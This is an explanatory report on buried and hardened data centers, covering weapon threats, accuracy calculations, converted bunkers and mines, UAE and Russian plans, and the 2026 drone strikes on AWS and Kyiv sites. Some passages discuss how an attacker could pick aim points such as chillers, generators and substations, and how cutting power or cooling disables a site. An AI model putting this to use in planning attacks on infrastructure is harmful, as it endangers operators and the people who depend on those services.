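# Underground and blast-hardened data centers and how much protection they give

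## What a buried or hardened data center is and what it must withstand

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers and the machinery that powers and cools them. Most look like large windowless warehouses and are about as strong. A buried data center has some or all of its equipment under soil or rock, in an old mine, a former military shelter or a cavern cut for the purpose. A hardened one may be above ground, with thicker walls and a thicker roof. *Hardening* means building or altering a structure so that it keeps working after blast, fragments, impact or ground shock (the stress wave that an explosion sends through soil or rock). Engineers harden a structure against a *design threat*, the heaviest attack they intend it to survive.

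Underground data centers have long been a small specialty. Miller (2026), in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*, notes that most of them occupy existing caves, mines and military shelters. Interest grew in 2026, after Iranian missiles and drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and Ukrainian drones hit several in Russia. During the Gulf attacks, Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* described ordinary data centers as soft targets. They are also attractive targets because, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, they are large, expensive and fixed in place, and a single strike hurts every bank, ministry or company that relies on the site. AI makes the problem worse by concentrating so much computing on a few very large campuses.

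### The parts of an AI data center

The computers take up little of an AI data center's site. They sit in racks a little over 2 meters tall, each covering about half a square meter of floor. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI. If about 70 percent of a one-gigawatt campus's power reaches the computers, the campus needs roughly 7,000 such racks, which would fill half a soccer field if packed side by side. Aisles, pipes and electrical gear multiply that area several times over, but the halls are still small compared with the whole site. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, planned for 1.2 gigawatts, occupies 3.5 square kilometers. Before the AI boom, a data center might have been a single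 city building of 9,000 to 28,000 square meters, according to Fortune (2026).

Almost all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat. A liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips, picks up the heat and passes it to a separate water circuit, which carries it out of the hall. Outdoors, air-cooled chillers (refrigeration units with large fans) or cooling towers (which evaporate water) commonly release the heat into the atmosphere. Older data centers could manage with fans and air conditioning, but Epoch AI explains that at AI power densities, blowing hot air out of the sides of the building is no longer enough, and the cooling equipment has to go outside.

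Power arrives through a substation, a yard of transformers that lower the grid's voltage, and some campuses also have their own gas turbines. Diesel generators take over when the main supply fails. Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* (2026) reports almost 40 generators at a single building, and plans for one site in Project Rainier, Amazon and Anthropic's computing project, include 238. Fiber-optic cables connect the campus to the outside world.

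Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes how the group finds and measures AI data centers, lists chillers, generators and substations as the three features that distinguish these sites from warehouses in satellite images. An attacker could use the same list to choose aim points.

The data halls are the easiest part to put underground, and they hold the computing hardware, which makes up about two thirds of the capital cost of a large site. Pumps, heat exchangers, batteries and switchgear can also go underground. So can transformers, which hydroelectric stations inside mountains have kept in caverns for decades, although the high-voltage line still comes to the surface somewhere. Diesel generators can run in a cavern if ducts supply air and remove the exhaust. Fiber is usually buried already, but it may enter the site by only a few routes.

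The last stage of cooling is the hard part to bury. Iron Mountain, a storage company, runs a data center in a former limestone mine at Boyers, Pennsylvania, and cools it with water from an underground reservoir. Even in this very favorable setting, the system described in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Iron Mountain Data Centers* includes a chiller plant on the surface.

### Four forms of protection

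The soil and rock above the roof of an underground room are its *overburden*. The usual boundary between shallow and deep comes from the National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005), a US National Academies study of how well weapons can destroy buried military sites. A structure is shallow if the roof of its working space is less than 20 meters below ground level, and deep if 20 meters or more of soil or rock cover that roof. The council puts all structures with roofs above ground level into one class. That class is worth splitting in two for data centers, because a bare concrete building and one under a mound of earth behave differently.

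A **reinforced surface building** has thick concrete walls, a thick roof, heavy doors and few openings. Crews can reach everything for repair, and cooling equipment can stand beside the data hall, but every face of the building is open to attack.

A **building covered with earth** stands at or near ground level under a mound of soil. The slope of the mound lets a blast wave pass over with less force, and the soil catches fragments. The council's example is a chemical weapons bunker under 8 meters of cover, including two concrete slabs, each a meter thick, with 3 meters of loose rock between them. These slabs, which engineers call burster slabs, are meant to break up a bomb or set it off before it reaches the roof.

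Builders make a **shallow buried structure** by digging a pit, building the rooms in it and putting soil back over them, a method called cut and cover. One command bunker in the council's study lies under 3 meters of soil, a one-meter burster slab, 3 meters of crushed rock, a second slab and another 3 meters of soil. Its concrete roof, beneath those 11 meters, is 2 meters thick.

A **deep cavern or mine** relies mainly on natural rock for protection. Many underground command complexes and missile tunnels are between 100 and 400 meters deep. Of the military examples, a missile tunnel has 120 meters of cover and a reserve command post has 400 to 700 meters. Commercial data centers in mines are much shallower. Fierce Network gives depths of 85 feet (26 meters) for one in Missouri, 125 feet (38 meters) for one in Kansas and 220 feet (67 meters) for Iron Mountain's. Pionen, a data center in a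 wartime civil defense shelter in Stockholm, is about 30 meters down. All four pass the 20-meter test if the quoted depth is measured to the ceiling. If it is measured to the floor, the Missouri site may only just pass.

Meeting the definition does not guarantee much protection, because it treats soil and rock alike, and a penetrator reaches very different depths in them. A *penetrator* is a bomb or missile warhead with a thick steel case that enters soil, rock or concrete before it explodes. The National Research Council calculated that a penetrator of about 2,700 kg striking at 500 meters per second would reach a depth of 7.5 meters in medium-strength rock and 79 meters in silty clay. That weapon would stop well short of a room under 20 meters of sound rock but would reach one under 20 meters of clay.

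### The range of threats

A designer chooses a design threat, which is the weapon the data center must withstand. Even excluding nuclear weapons, the heaviest options weigh several thousand times as much as the lightest. The values here are round numbers for common weapon types.

| Weapon | Typical warhead or bomb | Typical miss distance | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | 1–5 kg | About a meter, with a pilot steering by video | Almost any armed group |
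| Long-range attack drone | 20–100 kg | Several meters by satellite navigation, less with a pilot | Iran, Russia, China, the United States and others; the Houthis |
| Cruise missile | 300–500 kg | 5–15 m | Dozens of states; a few armed groups with a state sponsor |
| Ballistic missile | 500–1,000 kg | Tens of meters for recent guided types, hundreds for old ones | Dozens of states; a few armed groups with a state sponsor |
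| Ordinary guided bomb | 250–1,000 kg | 5 m with GPS, 30 m without | Air forces that can fly close to the target |
| Heavy penetrator | 2,300–13,600 kg | A few meters | The United States and a few other air forces |
| Nuclear weapon | Kilotons to megatons of TNT equivalent | Ten meters to several hundred | Nine states |

Long-range drones have changed the light end of this range the most. *Shahed-131 and 136*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists Iran's Shahed-136 with a range of 1,000 to 2,500 km and a price of $20,000 to $50,000. The Houthi movement in Yemen has fired them at ships, so an attacker no longer needs to have an air force, or even be a state, to reach a data center a thousand kilometers away. Russia builds its own version, the Geran. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* reports that its payload has grown from a warhead of about 50 kg to two mounted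 back to back that together weigh about 104 kg. Many Gerans now carry cameras and radio links, which let an operator watch live video and redirect the drone in flight, so the operator could aim for a particular transformer or row of chillers at a data center. Iran has added steel casing to some Shaheds to help them break into hardened targets, though even the heaviest drone warhead is far lighter than a 2,000-pound bomb.

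Guided bombs are heavier, and the attacker has to bring them much closer. The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Direct Attack Munition GBU-31/32/38* describes the most common American type, a tail kit that steers an existing bomb of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 pounds by satellite and inertial navigation. The kit cost about $22,000 in 2007, so accuracy is cheap. But the bomb glides at most 15 miles (24 km), so the aircraft has to survive that close to the target. The kit fits several warheads, including the 2,000-pound BLU-109, a penetrator. The next class up weighs 5,000 pounds, and the U.S. Air Force's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2020) records work on an improved model for "increasingly hardened targets". The heaviest guided bomb is the GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator, which weighs about 13,600 kg and which only the United States has.

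The choice among these depends on who might attack. An operator on the Arab side of the Gulf has to plan for Iranian drones and missiles, but has little reason to plan for a GBU-57, which Iran's own underground sites have had to face. Most American and Chinese data centers are inside their own countries' borders, which in the Modern War Institute's assessment protects them from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. Being inside the border gives less protection against a small drone launched from a truck nearby. Engineers therefore can't design to a government's request for a "bomb-proof" data center until it specifies which attacks the building must withstand.

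### Why accuracy changed the problem

Weapon designers state accuracy as circular error probable, or CEP: the radius of a circle around the aim point inside which half of the weapons land. If misses scatter equally in all directions in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one weapon lands within a distance R of the aim point is

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

The Soviet Scud-B, a ballistic missile of the 1960s, had a circular error probable (CEP) of roughly 450 meters, meaning that half the missiles fired would land within that distance of the target. One Scud-B would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of hitting a transformer yard 10 meters in radius, so an attacker would need some 2,000 missiles for even odds of at least one hit. With a CEP of 30 meters, nine weapons would give the same odds, and with a CEP of 5 meters, a single weapon would have a 94 percent chance of hitting.

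Older missiles were likely to land nearby rather than hit directly, so a structure mainly had to withstand blast. Blast pressure falls steeply with distance, so a strong wall and some earth could be enough. To survive a direct hit, a structure must also resist penetration. The weapon strikes the roof at a few hundred meters per second and, if its case holds and a delay fuse works, explodes inside the cover or the room. An explosion below the surface also sends far more of its energy into the ground than one on the surface. An accurate attacker can also drop a second bomb where the first one landed.

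Accuracy matters even for nuclear weapons. The National Research Council calculated that a 300-kiloton penetrator with a circular error probable (CEP) of 10 meters could collapse a tunnel in granite down to about 250 meters deep with 95 percent probability. With a CEP of 100 meters, that depth falls to about 150 meters.

Defenders can reduce this accuracy by jamming satellite navigation, which widens the American guided bomb's CEP from 5 meters to as much as 30. A Ukrainian air force official claimed in early 2026 that electronic warfare neutralizes nearly half of the Gerans in some night attacks. Jamming protects small targets better than large ones. At a CEP of 30 meters, a bomb aimed at that transformer yard hits it 7 percent of the time, but one aimed at the middle of a data hall 100 meters across hits the hall about 85 percent of the time. Jamming satellite navigation also does little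 against a drone whose operator is steering by video.

### Surviving rooms and a working data center

*Functional defeat* means stopping a facility from working without destroying its rooms, for instance by cutting its power or cooling. This may be easier for an attacker than breaking into the halls. The National Research Council acknowledged the possibility in 2005 but limited its calculations to physical destruction, so its depth figures cover how much rock keeps a tunnel from collapsing, but not whether the equipment inside still runs. This omission matters more for a data center than for most of the military sites in the study, which typically have duplicate ventilation, power and communications. A command post also needs little electricity compared with an AI campus. A gigawatt campus depends on a large grid connection and acres of cooling equipment, and an ordinary drone warhead can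 wreck a transformer or chiller that stands in the open.

Russia's Ministry of Digital Development included this distinction in recommendations it approved in October 2026. According to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026), strategic data centers still under construction should go underground or into bunkers, and all protective structures should keep the server halls, cooling and power supply running. A company that mainly wants its chips and data intact might need less, and accept weeks of outage while it replaces a substation. But the Russian recommendations count a facility as strategic if damage to it would disrupt government functions for an hour or more, so by that standard a cavern that loses electricity has failed even if it is undamaged.

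## Bunker and mine data centers in use and planned

Almost every underground data center in use occupies a space dug for another purpose. Armies and civil defense agencies dug some of these spaces to survive an attack. Mining companies dug others to extract limestone or olivine, and the thick roofs are rock they had no reason to remove. Only a few companies have excavated new caverns or deep basements for computers.

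For a designer, a site's origin matters as much as its depth. The builders of a military shelter chose its doors and air shafts to withstand a particular threat, even if the papers describing that threat are now lost or secret. A mine may well have more rock overhead, but its pillars, ventilation shafts and portals (tunnel mouths) only had to be good enough for mining.

### Shelters built for war

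Companies began moving servers into old bunkers in the mid-1990s. DCD's *From the mushroom cloud to cloud computing* (2025) links the trend to terrorist bombings in London, New York and Oklahoma City, which made city centers seem unsafe for computers. The bunkers already had nuclear protection, but the new owners were mostly worried about truck bombs, fires and collapsing buildings.

Pionen, the best-known conversion, is under a granite hill on Södermalm, an island in central Stockholm. Sweden dug it in 1943 to protect essential government functions. In the 1970s Sweden rebuilt it as a civil defense center for a government emergency unit in a nuclear war, according to a Gizmodo article quoted in Truthdig's *WikiLeaks’ Nuclear Bunker Is Like the Bat Cave, Only Cooler*. About 30 meters of rock separate it from the wooden houses and church above. Bahnhof, a Swedish internet provider, opened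 a data center there in September 2008 and rents space to customers who bring their own machines.

Pionen is tiny by current standards. Data Center Map's *Bahnhof* lists 1,100 square meters in total, including 500 for servers, and 0.8 megawatts of power. An AI rack of the kind described earlier draws more than 100 kilowatts, so Pionen's entire supply would run fewer than eight such racks.

Even this small conversion was difficult, as Bahnhof's chief executive, Jon Karlung, explained in an interview in *The Art of the Data Center* (Alger, 2012). Bahnhof blasted out another 4,000 cubic meters of rock and lowered the floor by almost 2 meters to make room for cables and cold air. The project took about two and a half years, roughly twice as long as Karlung had expected. He worried about groundwater, loose blocks and the church. The company put measuring instruments on nearby buildings during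 the blasting, and one explosion sent a piece of stone into a car parked outside the entrance. By 2012 the cabinets were almost full, and Karlung wished he had blasted more space, but he wasn't sure he would do it again.

Bahnhof first considered drilling into the hill and using the cold rock for cooling. Its advisers warned that the servers would eventually warm the whole hill and the system would stop working. Arithmetic supports this warning, since a block of granite 100 meters on each side would warm by about 11 degrees Celsius in a year if it absorbed 0.8 megawatts and lost no heat. Bahnhof chose outside air instead, supplemented by conventional cooling. The shelter already had a ventilation shaft to the top of the hill, built to supply air for people. More recently, Bahnhof added two heat pumps, with a combined capacity of 1 megawatt, that send waste heat into Stockholm's district heating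 network.

The former radar bunker at Ash, near Sandwich in Kent, had the clearest military purpose of the converted sites. Britain built it in the 1950s for ROTOR, a radar network that watched for Soviet bombers, so that operators could keep working through an atomic attack. DCD's *Inside the data center built to withstand a nuclear blast* (2025) describes a double outer wall with a layer of rubber inside it, a surrounding bed of sand, a reinforced concrete slab on top and corridors that turn at right angles, apparently to weaken a pressure wave. The engineers expected a blast, but the Soviet threat at the time was a small number of bombers carrying fission bombs.

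Taylor's *Underground data fortresses* puts the computing facility at Ash 100 feet (30 meters) below ground, but the cover above it is probably thinner. The bunker sits in a bed of sand with a slab over it, so builders dug it from above. That makes it a shallow buried structure in the terms used earlier, and 30 meters could at most be the depth of its lowest floor. Depth and overburden are easy to confuse, and operators have little reason to correct a reporter who quotes the larger number.

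Ash has a 3-megawatt power supply and uses about half of its capacity. Its racks average around 5 kilowatts, though some customers now ask for 20. The bunker's odd shape wastes floor space, and Rob Arnold, chief digital officer of its operator, Cyberfort, told DCD that chilled water warms up too much when piped from the surface to the halls. The cooling machinery and three diesel generators stand above ground. The previous owners built an underground extension for generators in the 1990s but never finished it, and Cyberfort may now fill it with servers instead.

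Less public detail is available about other converted shelters. Mount10, a Swiss company, converted two bunkers under the Alps in 1996 and nicknamed them Swiss Fort Knox. DCD repeats the description "nuke-proof" but doesn't specify the weapon yield or distance. In Korolyov, outside Moscow, the hosting company RuVDS runs a data center in a Soviet bunker that the military stopped using in the early 1990s. Heavy airtight metal doors divide it into compartments, according to *«Ростелеком» намерен строить дата-центры под землёй для защиты от БПЛА* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews.

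Private owners in the United States have also turned a few decommissioned missile sites into server rooms, storage and homes. The Atlas-F silos of the early 1960s are about 53 meters deep and 16 meters across, and the Air Force required them to survive a blast pressure of about 100 pounds per square inch, nearly seven times normal air pressure. But a silo is a vertical shaft with doors overhead instead of rock, so its depth gives no protection against a bomb that comes through the top. Each floor has only about 200 square meters, which suits backup storage better than an AI cluster.

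### Can Pionen withstand a hydrogen bomb?

Articles have claimed for years that Pionen can survive a hydrogen bomb. Pingdom's *The world's most super-designed data center*, published shortly after the data center opened, says in its introduction that the bunker can survive "a hit from a hydrogen bomb," but its list of facts says the designers meant it to survive a near hit. ABC News' *Cold War Meets Sci-Fi?* (2013) says Sweden originally built the shelter to withstand the blast of a hydrogen bomb.

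The original builders can't have designed Pionen to withstand a hydrogen bomb, because they finished in 1943, two years before the first nuclear explosion and nine years before the first hydrogen bomb test. If anyone designed it for that, it was during the rebuilding in the 1970s. That is plausible for a government command post, but none of these accounts cites a design document or a test. Bahnhof's brochure calls the shelter *kärnvapensäkert* (nuclear-proof) but gives no weapon yield or distance from the blast.

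A claim that a data center can withstand a hydrogen bomb means almost nothing without the bomb's yield and distance. Hydrogen bombs have ranged from less than 100 kilotons to 50 megatons. A door that could survive a 100-kiloton blast one kilometer away would need to be about eight kilometers from a 50-megaton blast, because the distance at which a blast falls to a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield.

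Karlung himself made a much weaker claim. He told Alger that the hill should withstand "at least a hit somewhere in Stockholm", but "not a hydrogen bomb outside the door", and that the computers would probably survive even if people did not. As far as the rock is concerned, this is believable, because thirty meters of granite is a great deal of shielding against an explosion several kilometers away. It gives much less protection against a direct hit, because a one-megaton bomb bursting on the ground digs a crater several tens of meters deep even in rock and shatters the rock around it.

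Swedish officials make similarly limited claims about ordinary shelters. The country has about 64,000 of them, and Myndigheten för civilt försvar's *Good to know about civil defence shelters* lists a nuclear weapon's blast and heat among the things they protect against. Krisinformation.se's *Civil defense shelters* adds that a shelter may not survive a direct hit, even from a bomb. Pionen, as a command center in solid granite, is presumably much stronger than an apartment cellar, but "nuclear-proof" in Swedish usage need not mean that a building can survive a nuclear hit.

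Bahnhof has also blasted new rooms and altered the entrance since any military engineer last checked the shelter, so any calculation from the 1970s would apply to the shelter before that work. A contributor to a mailing list for network operators, Nilsson (2008), wrote in *an over-the-top data center* that the servers stand outside the blastproof area. Nilsson offered no evidence, but a buyer concerned about blast would still want to see a plan with the doors marked on it. The main door is 40 centimeters of steel by Bahnhof's account and about 50 by Gizmodo's. The protection it gives also depends on the strength of its frame and the rock around it, and blast can enter through the air shaft as well.

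Bahnhof cites a Class 3 security rating. Its web page *Secure and sustainable data centres in Sweden* ties the rating to SSF 200, a Swedish standard that covers protection against burglary but not bombs.

People who sell bunker space play down its physical protection in interviews. Karlung said that most failures come from human error and that physical protection may not matter very much, but that customers like the solid feeling of rock and the publicity had been worth more than he could have spent on advertising. Arnold told DCD that Cyberfort does not advertise protection against a Russian attack and regards it as "a nice-to-have". A government choosing a site can reasonably expect Pionen to hold up well against fragments, small drones and distant blasts, but nobody has shown publicly what heavier weapons it can survive.

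### Mines that happen to be strong

Iron Mountain began in the early 1950s by storing bank and insurance records in a former iron mine in upstate New York, so that they would survive a nuclear war. Its largest underground data center is in a former U.S. Steel limestone mine at Boyers, north of Pittsburgh. The company's page *Western Pennsylvania Data Center* lists 330,000 square feet (about 30,700 square meters) of space for customers' computers and 15.5 megawatts of power. The company includes tornadoes, hurricanes, earthquakes, flooding and electromagnetic pulses among the dangers that the mine protects against, but does not mention bombs or missiles.

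Published dimensions for Boyers differ. Iron Mountain gives a depth of 220 feet (67 meters) and an underground lake of 100 acres, while the U.S. Department of Energy gives 200 feet (61 meters) and 35 acres. The 6-meter difference in depth would not matter for protection against tornadoes, but it is most of the distance that the 2,700 kg penetrator in the National Research Council's example travels through medium-strength rock. The thickness of the cover over a mine also varies with the shape of the hill above it, so a designer would need a survey that maps the thinnest places before relying on either figure.

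The data center is in that part of the mine because of the lake. Pumps lift cool lake water into heat exchangers, where it absorbs heat from a separate circuit that cools the computers. The warmed water runs back into the lake. Iron Mountain started the system in 2013, enlarged it in 2015 and added the chiller plant on the surface in 2018, partly as a backup and partly to use cold winter air.

The Department of Energy describes the supply of cool water as unlimited, compared with the few minutes of chilled water that most data centers store. At its full 15.5 megawatts, the data center would take about 11 hours to warm each meter of depth in a 35-acre lake by one degree Celsius, or about 30 hours if the lake covers 100 acres, assuming that no heat escaped into the rock. A one-gigawatt AI campus would warm the same water by one degree in 10 to 28 minutes. The lake could therefore cool the present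 data center through a long interruption at the surface, but it could cool an AI campus of that size only briefly.

Boyers fills up slowly, through small leases. Data Center Frontier's *Iron Mountain Lands 2.4 MW Lease at Pa. Underground Data Center* reports a single lease of 2.4 megawatts, which would take up almost a sixth of the site's power. Iron Mountain also advertises loading docks that can take a 53-foot truck trailer. These appeal to customers who move equipment in and out, but an entrance that size would need a very large door to keep a blast out.

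Lefdal Mine Datacenter, on the west coast of Norway, has the most room to grow. It occupies a former olivine mine beside a deep fjord, where a road descends past several levels of large side chambers. Cold fjord water cools a closed freshwater circuit through heat exchangers, then returns to the sea. The owners plan for about 120,000 square meters of space and at least 200 megawatts, but have installed only part of this. Norway's national supercomputer, Olivia, runs there. The mountain gives Lefdal heavy cover, but the business depends on cheap hydroelectric power and cold seawater. The mine was not designed to protect the connection to the fjord that its cooling needs.

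### New excavations for computers

Tencent, the Chinese internet company, cut its own tunnels for a data center in the limestone hills of Guizhou province. The site began trial operation in 2018 and has more than 30,000 square meters of tunnel floor. Tencent planned for 300,000 servers, which would need roughly 90 to 120 megawatts at 300 to 400 watts each, though the tunnels alone probably could not hold them all. Guizhou's mild air cools the halls for much of the year. Tencent advertised concealment and protection in general terms, along with low energy use, so security was at least part of the design, but there is no public statement of what the tunnels should survive.

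In 2021, Oracle announced a cloud data center 50 meters underground in Israel, according to ServerNews. Oracle was planning for a more specific danger, rocket fire, which planners in Israel routinely take into account. Unlike the owner of an old mine, the builders of such a site can choose the thickness of the roof, the route of the access tunnels and the position of the generators before anyone digs.

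Some data centers are deep underground for reasons unrelated to attack. Deutsche Telekom opened what it calls an AI factory in Munich in February 2026, and DW's *Is this Germany's most advanced AI factory?* (2026) places it 30 meters below ground. It has 14 groups of 512 Nvidia chips, or 7,168 in all. If each chip accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts, as in the racks described earlier, the site needs around 10 megawatts. A nearby stream cools the servers, and their heat warms the apartments above. The quoted depth is the same as Pionen's, but that doesn't mean the protection is the same, because the Munich site is beneath basement floors and Pionen is beneath granite.

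Bahnhof is preparing another rock site in Gothenburg, despite Karlung's doubts about repeating Pionen. It will reuse a Second World War bomb shelter with 6,000 square meters of floor space and nine-meter ceilings, and will be more than five times the size of the Stockholm site.

### The UAE's revised AI campus

In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced the UAE-US AI Campus, a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi on a single site of about 26 square kilometers. G42, an AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, leads the project with American partners. After Iran's attacks on the Gulf states, officials began to reconsider the campus's layout.

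Reuters reported the change on September 11, 2026, citing six anonymous sources, in a story The Straits Times carried as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Four said the project would now probably become a network of data centers spread across the country, and that the authorities were considering air defenses and putting some buildings underground. Two people said officials were also considering rooms inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling are also likely.

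G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review against the security and resilience standards for infrastructure of this size. The reply does not contradict the sources, who also expect the first phase to go ahead. That phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster whose first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. It will reportedly get some modifications against air attack. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how much the changes would affect cost and schedule. Warner (2026), in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*, discusses the campus alongside possible underground works at Dubai's new airport, which suggests that the UAE is rethinking more than its AI infrastructure.

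Most of the country is flat desert, where burying a data hall means digging a pit, building in it and covering it again. Unless the builders dig very deep, this puts only a few meters of sand, fill and concrete over the hall. That may be enough protection against drones, but it would be poor protection against a bunker-penetrating weapon.

Real rock cover is available in the mountains of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and northeast. Much of Ras Al Khaimah is mainly limestone, while many of Fujairah's mountains are made of often heavily fractured rock from an ancient ocean floor, so engineers would have to investigate each site separately. These emirates are also far from the present campus and include the parts of the UAE closest to Iran. A shorter flight leaves defenders less time to intercept Iran's long-range drones, although these can reach the whole country.

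Dispersal may be the larger change. With ten separate 500-megawatt sites, for example, an attacker would have to find and damage ten sets of substations and chillers, even if none were underground. No published plan gives the share of the 5 gigawatts that would go below ground. The reported interest in mountains concerns sensitive data, which needs far less power than training large AI models, so the part under solid rock could be quite small.

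### Russia's recommendations and the Rostelecom talks

Russia has proposed going further. Its digital ministry approved the recommendations mentioned earlier after Ukrainian drones hit data centers belonging to the technology company Yandex and the bank Sberbank. Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026) summarizes a report by the business newspaper Kommersant, which obtained the document. According to that summary, the ministry wants to divide critical data centers into three categories by the consequences of an attack. It wants the strategic sites, which make up the top category, K1, to be underground or in bunkers.

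The document applies to data centers at every stage, from design to operation, whoever owns them. But an operating data center can't easily move, so existing buildings would probably have to rely on the ministry's other measures, which include reinforcing sites, equipping them for electronic warfare and making them harder to see from the air.

Cawley (2026), in *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed*, leads with the effort to hide the buildings. Camouflage has limits for a large building whose coordinates are already on maps, because a drone that steers by satellite navigation does not need to see its target. It could still make the building harder for an operator steering by video to pick out in the last seconds of flight.

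"Underground or in a bunker" is also not yet a design standard. A concrete building at ground level might count as a bunker, and so might a cavern under 100 meters of rock. Meduza's summary of the recommendations doesn't specify a minimum thickness or the heaviest weapon that a K1 site must survive. The stated purpose is protection from drones and other aerial threats, but most of the construction would depend on whether the site must withstand a 50 kg drone warhead or a heavy missile.

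Rostelecom, Russia's state-controlled and largest internet provider, is the first big operator to discuss such a project. The business daily Vedomosti reported on November 2 that Rostelecom was in talks with the mining company Nornickel about jointly building an underground data center. English-language accounts differ on how firm the plans are. Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026) describes a plan to build. An Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Spur Hasty Russian Plans For Underground Data Centers* (2026) says only that Rostelecom has raised the possibility in talks. The Ars Technica account fits the details better, since ServerNews' fuller summary of the Vedomosti story gives no site, depth, capacity or opening date.

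According to ServerNews, Rostelecom describes three levels of protection. The first is a backup data center that holds copies of the data. The second spreads services and computing over several distant locations, and the third uses buried data centers for the most serious threats. The main customers would be government bodies and large companies that can't tolerate interruptions. Under this scheme, most of Rostelecom's computing would stay above ground and only a small part would go into rock.

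Nornickel would provide mining equipment, crews and sites in cold regions. Denis Patrikeyev, a consultant at iKS-Consulting, estimated that a buried data center would cost 30 to 40 percent more than a comparable one on the surface. The expected working life is 15 to 20 years. Cold air makes cooling easier, but much of Nornickel's mining is around Norilsk, an Arctic city whose power grid is not connected to the national one. A large data center there would compete with the mines and smelters for power from the same local stations. Blasting, dust and water from a working mine could also make a nearby chamber unsuitable for servers.

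### Existing sites beside one gigawatt

Power and cooling are bigger obstacles to a much larger underground site than floor space. A gigawatt campus needs about 7,000 of the AI racks described earlier. The computer space at Boyers would allow more than 4 square meters for each, which is close to a normal allowance with aisles, but the mine has power for only about 110 of them. A gigawatt site would also need space for transformers, pumps, pipes and batteries, and a way to remove all the heat.

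The table uses the best available power figure for each site. Operators do not always say whether a figure covers the computers alone or the whole facility, so the last column is approximate.

| Site | Origin | Power | Sites of this size needed for one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pionen, Stockholm | Wartime shelter, later a civil defense center | 0.8 MW | 1,250 |
| Ash, Kent | Military radar bunker | 3 MW | About 330 |
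| Deutsche Telekom, Munich | Underground building | About 10 MW (estimated from its chips) | About 100 |
| Boyers, Pennsylvania | Limestone mine | 15.5 MW | About 65 |
| Tencent, Guizhou | Tunnels cut for computers | About 100 MW (estimated from planned servers, some perhaps outside the tunnels) | About 10 |
| Lefdal, Norway | Olivine mine | 200 MW (planned) | 5 |

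## Drone and missile strikes on data centers, and what concrete and shallow earth can stop

As far as the reports describe them, the data centers that Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked in 2026 were ordinary buildings. The attacks therefore show how an unhardened data center fails, but provide little evidence of how a hardened one would perform.

### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

In early March, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, reported that "objects" had hit one of its UAE data centers and started a fire. A day later it identified them as drones. According to its statement, quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, drones hit two sites in the UAE directly, and a drone explosion near a site in Bahrain damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

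At one UAE site, firefighters shut off the power, including the generators, according to AWS posts that 404 Media reported. Backup generators don't help when crews have to cut all power before they can safely spray water, so a fire can stop machines that the explosion didn't damage.

JBizNews' *Amazon says 3 data centers were damaged by drone strikes*, which repeats a Business Insider report on an internal Amazon document, says that one site suffered "major structural damage" and that water inside a building reached 3 to 4 centimeters. The damage took 14 racks of cloud servers and five other racks offline. Nineteen racks is very few for a data center, so in those first days the loss of power and access may have stopped more computing than the explosions did.

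Further strikes hit Bahrain over the next few weeks, the last reported one in early April. Late that month, AWS expected repairs to take several months, according to Tom's Hardware. On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore some of the data. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes the notice, which covers all data that customers kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE's three availability zones. An availability zone is one or more data centers with their own power and network connections, set apart from the other zones so that one accident can't stop them all.

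That separation was too small to contain the war damage in Bahrain, which spanned several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its multi-zone services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Most customers had restarted in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach. AWS was replacing equipment but gave no date for reopening.

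Some accounts say the Amazon sites were destroyed. AWS describes damaged buildings and data it can't restore, which could mean anything from a wrecked hall to a standing one with burnt or wet storage equipment. Those two kinds of damage would call for different protection, and AWS has not published enough to show which occurred.

### Kyiv, Yandex and Sberbank

Russia attacked data centers and network sites in Kyiv from September 23 to 26. h.ua's *Удари по дата-центрах Києва* (2026) gives the sequence. The first strikes damaged a central exchange, where internet providers pass traffic to one another. On September 24, Russia destroyed the hosting company CityHost's equipment and a data center that housed MiroHost's machines. It hit Cosmonova, a data center and telecom company, on September 25 and again the next morning. The second strike disabled the core of Cosmonova's network. About 100,000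 households in and around the city lost internet access. 24 Канал's *Дата-центр компании Cosmonova получил повреждения в результате российской атаки* (2026) reports that Russia used drones in the first Cosmonova strike.

Recovery times in Kyiv varied widely. Kolo.TB, an internet provider hit for the third time, expected to be back within hours. Cosmonova decided its data center was too damaged to reopen, but it had copies of its customers' data elsewhere and moved their services there.

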